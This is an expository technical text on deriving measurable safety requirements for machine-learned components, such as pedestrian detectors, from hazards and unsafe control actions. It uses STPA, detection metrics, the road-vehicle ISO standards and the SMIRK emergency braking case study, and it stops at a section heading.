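# Measurable safety requirements for AI components: deriving them from safety goals and unsafe control actions

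## Safety goals, unsafe control actions and the parts of a measurable requirement

A safety requirement for an AI component states how the component must behave, or how its developers must build it, so that the system around it does not cause harm. An AI component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include a pedestrian detector in a car, a neural network that steers an aircraft, and a language model that answers a driver's questions. A requirement is measurable when a tester can follow a stated procedure and reach a pass or fail result.

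Engineers cannot find such requirements by studying the component alone. A detector draws boxes on images, and the injury happens later, when the car does not brake. Safety work therefore starts from the harm and works back to the component. The sequence in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is typical: hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigations, a specification of safety requirements, and only then design and testing. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) count the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 among the most notable accidents rooted in poor requirements.

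### Losses, hazards and safety goals

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts, so it suits software. The running example in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) practical STPA handbook is an airliner's automatic wheel brake, which contains no AI and is simple enough to illustrate all of the method's terms. The pilots arm this autobrake before landing, and a computer called the brake system control unit applies the brakes automatically after touchdown. It also applies them when the crew rejects a takeoff.

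A loss involves anything of value that the stakeholders are unwilling to lose, such as lives, the aircraft, the mission or a reputation. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. For the autobrake, the relevant hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Designers can influence hazards, but losses also depend on conditions outside their control. They can influence where the aircraft stops, for example, but not whether a fuel truck is standing there. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this vocabulary, because it names only one of many causes, and an analyst who starts from it will tend to overlook the others. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

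A hazard can be restated as a constraint on the whole system. For example, the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to objects on the ground becomes the constraint that it must keep its distance from them. Road-vehicle engineers call a statement at this level a safety goal. The handbook then refines the hazard into more specific ones, such as the aircraft slowing down too little after landing. The matching constraint is that the aircraft must decelerate within TBD (to be determined) seconds of landing, at a rate of at least TBD metres per second squared. TBD recurs throughout the handbook's requirements, and much of the difficulty in the rest of the subject is replacing it with a number.

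### The four steps of STPA

The first step is to define the losses, hazards and system constraints. The second is to draw a control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback between parts of the system. The flight crew arms and disarms the control unit, the control unit commands the brakes, and wheel-speed sensors and weight-on-wheels switches send feedback upward. Every controller in the diagram has a control algorithm, which picks the command, and a process model, the controller's current picture of the world ("the aircraft has landed"). The diagram shows only that a command can travel along a path, not that it will be obeyed.

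In the third step, the analyst examines how each command could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways. A controller may withhold the command, give it where it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, for commands with a duration, stop it too soon or hold it too long. The analyst records each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and a link to the hazard. The context is especially important because engineers would not build a command that was dangerous in every situation. Braking, for example, becomes an unsafe control action during a normal takeoff.

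Negating the entry gives a constraint on the controller, almost mechanically:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action of the autobrake | Constraint on the autobrake |
|---|---|---|
| Command withheld | No braking during the landing roll, although armed | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Command given | Braking during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
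| Wrong time | Braking starts more than TBD seconds after touchdown | Must start braking within TBD seconds of touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to TBD taxi speed | Must keep braking until the aircraft reaches TBD taxi speed |

For commands with a size or a direction, the second type has further entries, such as braking too weakly or harder on one side than the other.

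Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but this claim covers only the categories. An analyst can still overlook a context and therefore miss the constraint it would have led to. They also report that, in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. This is probably best treated as encouraging rather than settled, since they advocate the method and the handbook cites workshop presentations instead of describing the comparisons in detail.

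At this step, the analyst must list an unsafe control action even where a safeguard exists, a rule that matters a good deal for AI components. For example, pilots can brake by hand if the autobrake does nothing on landing, but Leveson and Thomas still count this as unsafe, because the safeguard may fail or may not suffice, and because nobody would deliberately design an autobrake to do nothing on landing just because there is a backup.

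The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why the system might fail to carry out a correct one. The autobrake may register the aircraft as stationary because the anti-skid function has momentarily brought the measured wheel speed to zero, or as airborne because the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway. It may also send the right command to an actuator that responds too slowly. These scenarios lead to requirements on other parts of the system. An engineer might conclude from the hydroplaning scenario that the landing signal fed back to the autobrake should not depend on wheel speed alone.

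Such scenarios have happened without any part breaking. The handbook describes a Tupolev airliner that touched down softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012. The weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power, and the aircraft ran into a highway embankment. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the opposite error on the Mars Polar Lander. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal in mid-air, the computer shut down the descent engines as specified, and the craft hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour. A learned detector can make the same two mistakes, missing a real event or registering a false one, and it makes them at some rate in ordinary operation.

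Traceability means that every item in the analysis is linked to the item above it. These links are easy to get wrong. The handbook's table of unsafe control actions links braking during takeoff to two sub-hazards, deceleration past the decision speed and insufficient acceleration. But the text after the table gives the second link the number for asymmetric acceleration in the list of sub-hazards. This error is harmless in a textbook, but in a project with thousands of requirements it could leave a hazard with nothing traced to it.

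### From a constraint to a number

STPA yields constraints with blanks for values, which come mostly from physics and from a decision about how much risk is tolerable. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that an aircraft touches down at 70 metres per second with 1,100 metres of runway left, and that its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 70² / (2 × 3), or about 817 metres, and the remaining 283 metres allow a delay of roughly four seconds before braking. The permissible delay depends on the conditions, so somebody has to fix those before the blank has a single correct value. On a wet runway, where the brakes slow the aircraft by 2.5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 980 metres and the permissible delay falls to 1.7 seconds.

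The requirement "the detector shall detect pedestrians" resembles the constraint that the autobrake must brake on landing, but it cannot be tested. Taken literally, it demands perfection, so a single missed pedestrian would fail it, and the National Academies state plainly that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect. If it is read as allowing misses, it sets no limit on them, so no result could fail it. It also doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian may be, in what light, how soon the detector must detect them, or whether detecting them once and then losing them for a second counts.

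An engineer can define touchdown for the autobrake by a load on the wheels, but "pedestrian" is harder to define. Shahbeigi and Hawkins follow earlier work in calling it an inherently unspecifiable concept, because no list of properties separates people on foot from everything else in a camera image. The National Academies raise the same question about specifying that an image contains a car. Developers instead collect images and use people's labels in place of a definition. This substitute is incomplete, because no dataset holds every possible input, and its consistency depends on the labellers. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. That figure does not transfer to images of pedestrians, but it suggests that part of a detector's measured error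 may come from the labels.

A full specification is thus out of reach, but a partial one can still be testable. It needs seven parts. The values below are invented for illustration:

| Part | Autobrake | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context in which the requirement applies | Wet or dry runway, at least 1,100 m left at touchdown | City streets in daylight, car at no more than 50 km/h |
| Condition that brings it into force | Autobrake armed, main wheels on the ground | Person on foot 10 to 40 m ahead, at least half visible |
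| Metric | Time from touchdown to brake command | Number of frames in which the detector reports the person |
| Threshold | At most 1.7 seconds | At least 8 frames out of 10 |
| Window of inputs | One landing | Any 10 consecutive frames, or one second of video |
| Permitted failure probability | 1 landing in 1,000 | 1 window in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

The window is easy to forget, but whether the requirement protects anyone can depend on it. Suppose a detector misses ten frames in a hundred. If the misses are isolated, they will hardly affect a car that combines successive frames. If they are consecutive, at ten frames a second, the detector detects nothing for a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. The average over the hundred frames is the same in both cases.

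The last two rows separate two kinds of doubt. The permitted failure probability concerns the component and admits that it will sometimes fail. The confidence concerns the test and limits the chance that a bad component passes by luck. Together they fix how much testing the requirement demands. If a component fails with probability *p* per trial, it survives *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, a tester who sees no failures needs

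*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1/1,000 and *C* = 95%, this gives 2,995 trials with no failures. One failure raises the number to roughly 4,700. For *p* = 1/1,000,000, the number is about three million even with no failures. The trials must also be independent. Overlapping windows from the same drive show the same person in the same light, so 2,995 of them may amount to only a few dozen independent trials.

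### Counting errors: recall and precision

Most requirements on detectors and classifiers use a handful of metrics that rest on four counts. A true positive is a correct report that the object is there, and a true negative is a correct report that it is not. A false positive is a report of something absent. A false negative is a miss. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 10,000 images, of which 200 contain a pedestrian:

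| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| No pedestrian | 60 false positives | 9,740 true negatives | 9,800 |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, TP / (TP + FN), here 180 / 200 or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, TP / (TP + FP), here 180 / 240 or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 99.2%. Accuracy is close to useless for a rare object because a detector that never reported anyone would score 98%.

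A false negative tends to lead to the first kind of unsafe control action, a withheld command, as with the airliner at Moscow. A false positive tends to lead to the second, a command given where it does harm, as with the lander on Mars. A requirement on recall therefore guards against a car failing to brake, and a requirement on precision, or on some other measure of false alarms, guards against it braking hard on an open road. Developers can usually raise recall or precision by giving up some of the other, so a detector could meet a set of requirements that covers only recall while reporting many pedestrians who aren't there.

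Neither number alone is a good measure of safety. If the 10,000 images came from a camera at ten frames a second, they cover less than 17 minutes, and the 60 false positives amount to 216 an hour. The 75% precision doesn't reflect this rate. Precision also depends on how common pedestrians are in the test set. With 2,000 pedestrians among the 10,000 images, the same detector with the same error rates would reach a precision of about 97%.

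Recall also has a weakness, because it would be 90% whether the 20 missed people were all 80 metres away or all directly in front of the bumper. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report from earlier work that high or low recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, because much depends on the operating context. They give the example of a speed-limit sign, which matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. A requirement can partly address this by including distance and visibility in its condition and setting a separate threshold for each range.

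Finally, a requirement can mislead if it ignores sample size. With 180 detections out of 200, the measured recall is 90%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is only about 86%. These data meet a requirement for "a recall of at least 90%" but not one for "a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence". Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention that Herd and Burton propose building sample size, model calibration and dataset coverage into the metrics themselves, which would make the more cautious reading the default.

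### Who or what the requirement constrains

A requirement on recall constrains the model's behaviour. The model is one of six things that a requirement can constrain, and deriving a full set usually produces requirements on several of them.

| Addressee | Example for a pedestrian detector | Counterpart for the autobrake |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training images cover night, rain and people in wheelchairs | None |
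| Training | A missed pedestrian costs more in training than a false alarm | None |
| Model behaviour | Recall of at least a stated value between 10 and 40 m | Brake command within 1.7 seconds of touchdown |
| Monitor | A check on each image slows the car when fog blinds the camera | Fault detection that alerts the crew |
| Surrounding system | A radar provides a second source; the car has a speed limit | A separate path for manual braking |
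| People | The driver takes over within a stated time | The crew switches off a misbehaving control unit |

The first two rows have no counterpart for the autobrake because programmers wrote its rules directly. For a learned component, the data are the closest equivalent to source code. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report a common grouping of data requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The main advantage of these requirements is that a developer can check them before training begins. They are also the furthest from the harm, since a dataset may meet all of them and still produce a model that fails to detect people.

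It matters which of the six addressees a requirement is assigned to, because each addressee depends on different evidence and fails in a different way. The model and the monitor differ most. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 encounters and a monitor catches 90% of the misses in time, so that one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong. If the detector has no requirement of its own, a later version may miss ten in 100 without violating anything. One encounter in 100 then goes wrong, although the monitor still catches 90% of the misses. The rate may be even higher, since fog that blinds the detector may also blind a monitor that uses the same camera.

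There is a reasonable case for relying on the monitor, because engineers know how to specify and verify a simple check on speed or distance but not a deep neural network. The case is weaker when the monitor itself relies on machine learning. The National Academies point out that a detector of the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system, often needs learned perception to recognise fog or rain, and so makes errors too. They add that detectors of novel objects are never perfect, because a network learns to represent only the features its training task required. Under the STPA rule about safeguards, the component's own unsafe behaviour still needs a requirement even when there is a monitor.

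### The three road-vehicle standards

Road vehicles have the most developed standards for this work, and three from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of it. ISO 26262, the functional safety series, deals with malfunctions. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* gives its scope as safety-related systems with electrical or electronic parts in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built and the result is still dangerous. It applies where safety depends on proper awareness of the situation and the system gets that awareness from sensors and algorithms. If these standards applied to the autobrake, ISO 26262 would cover a control unit that loses power, and ISO 21448 would cover a landing signal that fails to come because the wheels are hydroplaning. A pedestrian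 detector has both problems, but its typical error is a functional insufficiency.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a less formal type of document than an International Standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems. It also extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies, using a causal model from which developers derive safety requirements. Its scope includes systems that ISO 21448 does not cover, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. Separate clauses cover the derivation of AI safety requirements, architecture and development measures, data, and measures during operation, roughly matching the addressees above. One informative annex works through an STPA example,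 and another lists performance metrics.

ISO deliberately left hazard analysis out of the document's scope, so the safety goals must come from the vehicle level. It also left out detailed requirements on process or product, stating that the range of applications is too wide and the state of the art changes too quickly for them. The document explains how to derive a threshold but leaves the threshold itself to each project and its safety argument.

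ISO marked the 2024 edition "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, and the planned revision seems to have since changed format from a PAS to a full International Standard. The preliminary work item 8800-2, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, moved to stage 00.98 on 16 March 2026, which ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* defines as "Proposal for new project abandoned". The companion proposal for a Part 1 has also lapsed. However, ISO had already received another proposal for a Part 2, without the PAS label, on 3 March 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements that hold for any AI technology, which later parts are to refine for methods such as machine learning.

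ISO began two supporting projects on 2 June 2026. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* is directly relevant to acceptance criteria, and the second document will cover applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. ISO registers projects before a committee draft exists, so engineers will keep working from the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 for some time.

### What methods exist for the derivation

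The standards assume that someone knows how to derive a threshold for a learned component from a safety goal. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, both at the University of York, surveyed the literature on this and found few studies that try to derive safety requirements for machine-learned components systematically, with a traceable link to the system level. Most research on requirements for machine learning does not treat the component as part of a larger system.

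The University of York produced two of the best-known frameworks in the area. SACE guides the safety assurance of an autonomous system as a whole, and AMLAS does the same for the machine-learned component inside it. Between the two, a requirement on "the perception component" has to become a requirement on a model and its data, which is the step at issue here. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that neither framework explains in detail how to structure such requirements, judge them or demonstrate their traceability. Their criticism carries some weight because Hawkins is the lead author of both frameworks.

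The survey found no concrete solution for traceability. Husen and colleagues combine six modelling techniques, including STPA, and connect their elements in a matrix, but don't give the rationale for the connections. Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing low-level software requirements with training datasets, network architectures and learning configurations, but the survey judges that their proposal needs more detail before anyone can assess it. Robustness still has no agreed formal definition. The survey found only one framework that supplies a benchmark for assessing a dataset's quality against its requirements. It is a narrative survey with no stated search protocol, so it may have missed work, particularly unpublished work inside companies.

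They suggest attaching a satisfaction argument to each link, which is a written reason why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the upper one. A link alone shows that a recall threshold belongs to the goal of not hitting pedestrians. Engineers writing the argument would have to explain why 90% is enough, at which distances and over how many frames, and a reviewer could then challenge their reasoning. They expect runtime verification and monitoring to be essential for whatever a partial specification leaves open.

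## Pedestrian emergency braking: from an unsafe control action to a detector requirement

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It has only one command, so it is a convenient case for a full derivation from loss to detector requirement. Acar Celik and colleagues did such a derivation for a learned pedestrian detector in a 2022 SAFECOMP conference paper. They went from unsafe control actions to loss scenarios and stated these as erroneous outputs of the detector.

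### The chain in both directions

In the control structure, a camera sends images to the detector, the detector reports pedestrians to a brake controller, and the controller commands the brakes. The driver can also brake. The detector supplies part of the controller's process model, namely whether someone is in the car's path and how far away, but it issues no commands. The unsafe control actions therefore belong to the controller, which may follow its rules correctly and still do the wrong thing because the detector's report was wrong.

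The entries in this table are illustrative:

| Link | Braking withheld | Braking commanded |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury of a pedestrian | Injury to people in the car or in the car behind |
| Hazard | The car is too close to a pedestrian to stop at its current speed | The car is slowing hard on an open road with traffic behind it |
| Safety goal | The car must brake in time for a pedestrian in its path | The car must not brake hard without cause |
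| Unsafe control action | The controller does not command braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | The controller commands emergency braking when nobody is in the path |
| Loss scenario | The detector reports nobody although a pedestrian is visible | The detector reports a pedestrian where there is a traffic cone |
| Detector requirement | A limit on misses, by distance and over successive frames | A limit on false reports, per image or per hour |

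For the autobrake, a loss scenario included a cause that an engineer could fix, such as a wheel-speed reading of zero on a wet runway. Engineers can rarely find such a cause in a neural network, because its errors come from millions of learned weights and nobody can identify the faulty one. The scenario can instead be stated as an output of the network. A tester can then compare outputs with labelled images and count the errors, which gives a metric for each scenario.

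The drawback is that the scenario no longer includes a cause. The detector could fail to report a visible pedestrian because of fog, a dark coat or a gap in the training images, and developers would need a different remedy for each. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis towards such causes, also using an emergency-braking example.

The two columns trade off against each other because both depend on a single setting. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers choose the score above which a report counts. Suppose a person in deep shade scores 0.40 and a traffic cone scores 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports neither, and the car may hit the person. With a threshold of 0.35, it reports both, and the car brakes for a cone. Because the cone scores higher than the person, no threshold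 can exclude the cone and still detect the person. A requirement on misses alone would lead developers to lower the threshold, while one on false reports alone would lead them to raise it. If no threshold meets both requirements, they need a better detector.

Braking only after three consecutive reports can ease the conflict a little, because an isolated false report then doesn't trigger the brakes. But at ten frames a second, this delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 4 metres.

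### Detection range and the number of frames

The left-hand column needs a distance, and this follows from braking physics. With speed *v*, latency *t*, deceleration *a* and a safety margin *m*, the controller must decide to brake before the pedestrian is closer than

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *m*.

The example below assumes a stationary pedestrian, 0.4 seconds between the last image needed and full braking, a margin of 2 metres and ten frames a second. These values are invented. The last two columns show how many frames there are between when the detector can first make out the pedestrian, at 80 or 50 metres, and the latest point for a decision.

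| Speed | Deceleration | Latest decision | Frames from 80 m | Frames from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² (dry road) | 21 m | 42 | 20 |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 32 m | 34 | 13 |
| 70 km/h | 7 m/s² (dry road) | 37 m | 22 | 6 |
| 70 km/h | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 57 m | 11 | None |

A requirement that starts at 50 metres is adequate in the first three rows but too late in the fourth, where the controller should have braked by that distance. The range therefore means little unless the requirement also states a maximum speed and road condition.

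More frames help only if the errors are at least partly independent. A detector that missed half of 22 frames at random would almost never miss them all, but one that can't recognise someone in a dark coat may miss all 22. Requirement sets for detectors therefore often also limit misses within a short run of frames.

Published derivations can be rougher than this. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues require detection at 50 metres. They reason that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h per second, so a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate the car stops in three seconds but covers only 25 metres, because its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. It would cover 50 metres in three seconds without slowing, which may be where the figure came from.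 The error, if it is one, is on the safe side and leaves 1.5 seconds at full speed for detection and delay. However, anyone who reuses the 50 metres for a faster car relies on a margin that nobody chose deliberately.

Gauerhof and colleagues add that the detector should not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The reported position should also be within 50 centimetres of the true one. They leave unnecessary stopping out of scope, so their requirements cover only the first of the two unsafe control actions.

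### SMIRK's requirements

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, reused much of this set and added the other direction. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published a complete safety case (a structured argument with its evidence) for the system's learned part. The training data are also public, according to the companion software publication, *SMIRK* (2022), so outsiders can check the work. The operational design domain is deliberately minimal: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a car at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

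The system requirement is that SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". This rules out both missing a pedestrian and braking when no such collision is imminent, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but with very low controllability, because the driver cannot counteract it. Counting on the driver to brake is questionable, because emergency braking matters most when the driver has not braked. An STPA analyst would list a missed pedestrian as unsafe whatever the driver might do.

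SMIRK's radar tracks objects and computes the time to collision, assuming that car and object keep their current motion. Once this time falls below 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the detector, a YOLOv5 neural network. If the detector reports a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution check tests whether the object resembles the training images. The check uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. If the detection passes this check and some hand-written plausibility rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be in mid-air, SMIRK brakes at full power.

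Applying the requirements only to those last four seconds focuses them on the time when a collision is near. *Towards safety aware pedestrian detection in autonomous systems* (2022) supports this choice, finding that time to collision, though simple, can select the potentially dangerous interactions in a driving dataset. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range of SMIRK's requirements. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, the radar triggers the detector at about 94 metres, and no numerical requirement applies for the first 0.6 seconds.

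An independent team tested the detector on 208,884 images that its developers had not used. The table gives the results for four requirements, with and without the out-of-distribution check:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
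| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the tests | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met two further requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50 centimetres. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, within the 100 milliseconds available at ten images a second.

Neither version meets all the requirements as written. The detector alone produces too many false positives, and the detector with the check has too many windows with repeated misses. Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector with the check meets all the requirements, but only because the tests allowed 3% of windows to fail. The requirement is success in 99% of sequences, so at most 1% may fail.

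### Where the thresholds came from

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the guidance for York's AMLAS framework, then validated it empirically in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. These showed that SMIRK can reach the figure, but the figure isn't derived from a tolerable collision rate. It is also stricter than it looks, because the test divides correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

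The limits on misses are also poorly matched. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would just meet the limit within 50 metres, but about 4% of its five-frame windows would contain two or more misses. To keep this share at 1%, it could miss no more than about 3.3% of images, and fewer if the misses came in clusters. In practice, whether a detector passes depends on the window requirement, which the tests relaxed.

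The five-frame window also lasts longer in SMIRK than in the earlier project. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed a camera that takes 30 frames a second, so five frames lasted a sixth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes ten frames a second, so five frames last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h covers almost 10 metres. A requirement written in seconds or metres would not have changed with the camera's frame rate.

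Borg and colleagues chose the confidence threshold to meet the limit on false positives. A threshold of 0.448 kept false positives at 0.1% per image on the validation images. On the verification images, which showed different people and objects, the same threshold produced twice that rate. They used the out-of-distribution check to remedy this.

### What the check gained and lost

With the check, SMIRK rejected every pyramid and cube. The pyramids stood in for objects that the car should not brake for, and they made up about half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres. Only 5,880 of the images in this range contained no pedestrian, so the detector mistook a pyramid for a person in nearly 3% of them. The published figure of 0.21% is much smaller because it is calculated over all the images, 96% of which contain a pedestrian.

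The other half of the false positives were children, and in most of these cases the detector had found a real child but drawn the box too loosely. The test counts a report as correct only if the reported box and the true box share at least half of the area they jointly cover. A loose box around a real child therefore counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues point this out and reserve the term "ghost braking" for errors of the whole system.

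The check also discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. The verification images contain three figures. In the published counts, a male construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the discarded detections, a child for 203 and a woman in business clothes for 13. All three followed the same scripted routes, so each should appear in about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of his images at this range. This is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures was 3.2%.

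Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most troublesome group, and children passed easily. SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but the requirement sets no numerical target. The development images contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the check was meant to reject anything that did not resemble those images. Borg and colleagues set the check's threshold so that the number of rejected samples roughly matched the number of known outliers in the validation set, rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of rejected pedestrians.

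Two design decisions make a wrong rejection worse. First, once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as anomalous in every later frame, so one error can cancel braking for the rest of the encounter. Per-image error rates don't measure this effect. Second, the check runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking but never cause it. It makes one of the two unsafe control actions less likely but the other more likely, and it can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

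The system tests were more favourable. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame every time. It also braked in all 25 repetitions with slightly varied values, and it never braked for a basic shape. Even if we treat these 50 encounters as independent, the failure rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

Two of the 25 encounters ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car had slowed to about 3 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. No detector could have prevented the second collision, since stopping from 16 m/s takes about 18 metres even without any delay. But with the latency and deceleration assumed in the illustration above, the car should have slowed by 4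 or 5 m/s before impact. The test passed because its criterion was that SMIRK starts braking. The stated purpose of the system requirement includes reducing the speed of an unavoidable impact, but no acceptance criterion covers this.

### Finding missing scenarios with guidewords

Analysts who write loss scenarios as detector outputs tend to consider only misses and false alarms. Guidewords can help them find other failures. They come from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry in which analysts applied words such as "more" and "less" to the flow in a pipe and asked what would follow. Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapt the method to perception in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They look for hazardous internal system states, in which the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from reality.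 The definition excludes minor differences because every such model lags slightly behind the world and has limited precision.

At the level of the whole vehicle they use three simple prompts: omission, commission and incorrect. Their example of commission is emergency braking with no obstacle ahead, which they expect to lead to a requirement on the detector's false positives. The next table applies these prompts to what SMIRK's brake controller needs to know:

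| Prompt | Scenario | Treatment in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The detector misses a visible pedestrian | Limits on misses per image and per window |
| Omission | The radar does not track the pedestrian, so the detector never runs | None in the detector requirements |
| Commission | The detector reports a cone as a pedestrian | Limit on false positives, out-of-distribution check |
| Incorrect position | The detector places the pedestrian beside the car's path | Position error of at most 50 cm |
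| Incorrect timing | The report arrives too late | At least ten images a second |
| Incorrect duration | The detector loses the pedestrian while the car is braking | Covered only in part, since the system requirement concerns the start of braking |
| Incorrect view of its own state | The system does not register dirt on the camera | Outside the operational design domain |

The gap in the second row is probably the most important. All of SMIRK's numerical requirements apply only after the radar reports an object on a collision course, so the detector could meet them all while the car drives into someone the radar missed. The remedy is a requirement on the surrounding system. SMIRK's tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because Borg and colleagues gave all the simulated pedestrians the same radar signature, a limitation they acknowledge.

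The last row means the car needs a way to stay out of the excluded conditions. An early version of the out-of-distribution check examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but the background dominated the comparison, so it could not reject the basic shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, so it is probably worse at preventing the car from leaving the operational design domain.

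The guide word "less" also applies to pedestrians who are only partly visible because they are just entering the camera's view, as happens at the start of many roadside encounters. The verification data included 1,031 images of people at the edge of the frame, and SMIRK with its check missed 22% of them. Borg and colleagues recorded this as a known weakness, but the requirements set no separate limit for it.

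Guidewords provide no rates, and they depend on the analyst's imagination, since Molloy and McDermid themselves describe the search for hazards as a creative process. Still, adding them to STPA takes little extra work. Analysts already check the brake controller for the four ways a command can be unsafe, and they can use guidewords to ask similar questions about the information it relies on.

### Work since 2022

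SMIRK predates ISO/PAS 8800, and later research has concentrated on what it left open. In the same year, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Missing Link* that safety cases for automated driving state their requirements at system level, while those for perception components cover only the component. They proposed a template for a deductive argument connecting the two levels. Such an argument would have had to justify SMIRK's 93%. Shahbeigi and Hawkins later cited SMIRK as a practical application of AMLAS. Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) then published a worked example for an automotive perception component in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*.

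The credit for an attentive driver has also been questioned. Under ISO 26262, a hazard that drivers can easily control can receive a low rating, down to QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues from case studies that deficiencies in learned perception can have critical safety implications even in components rated QM.

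Tolksdorf (2026) takes another approach to the conflict over the confidence threshold. The system accounts for uncertainty about the pedestrian's detection and movement, rather than relying on a yes-or-no report, and selects the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk. It can steer around a pedestrian as well as brake, and in an evaluation that included real-world tests, steering and braking together avoided more collisions than braking alone. If a car can still steer clear when it is too close to stop, the decision can wait until the car is closer to the pedestrian. The detector then has more frames available, and its requirements must be derived again.

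## Lane centring: from a failure rate per hour to recall and precision

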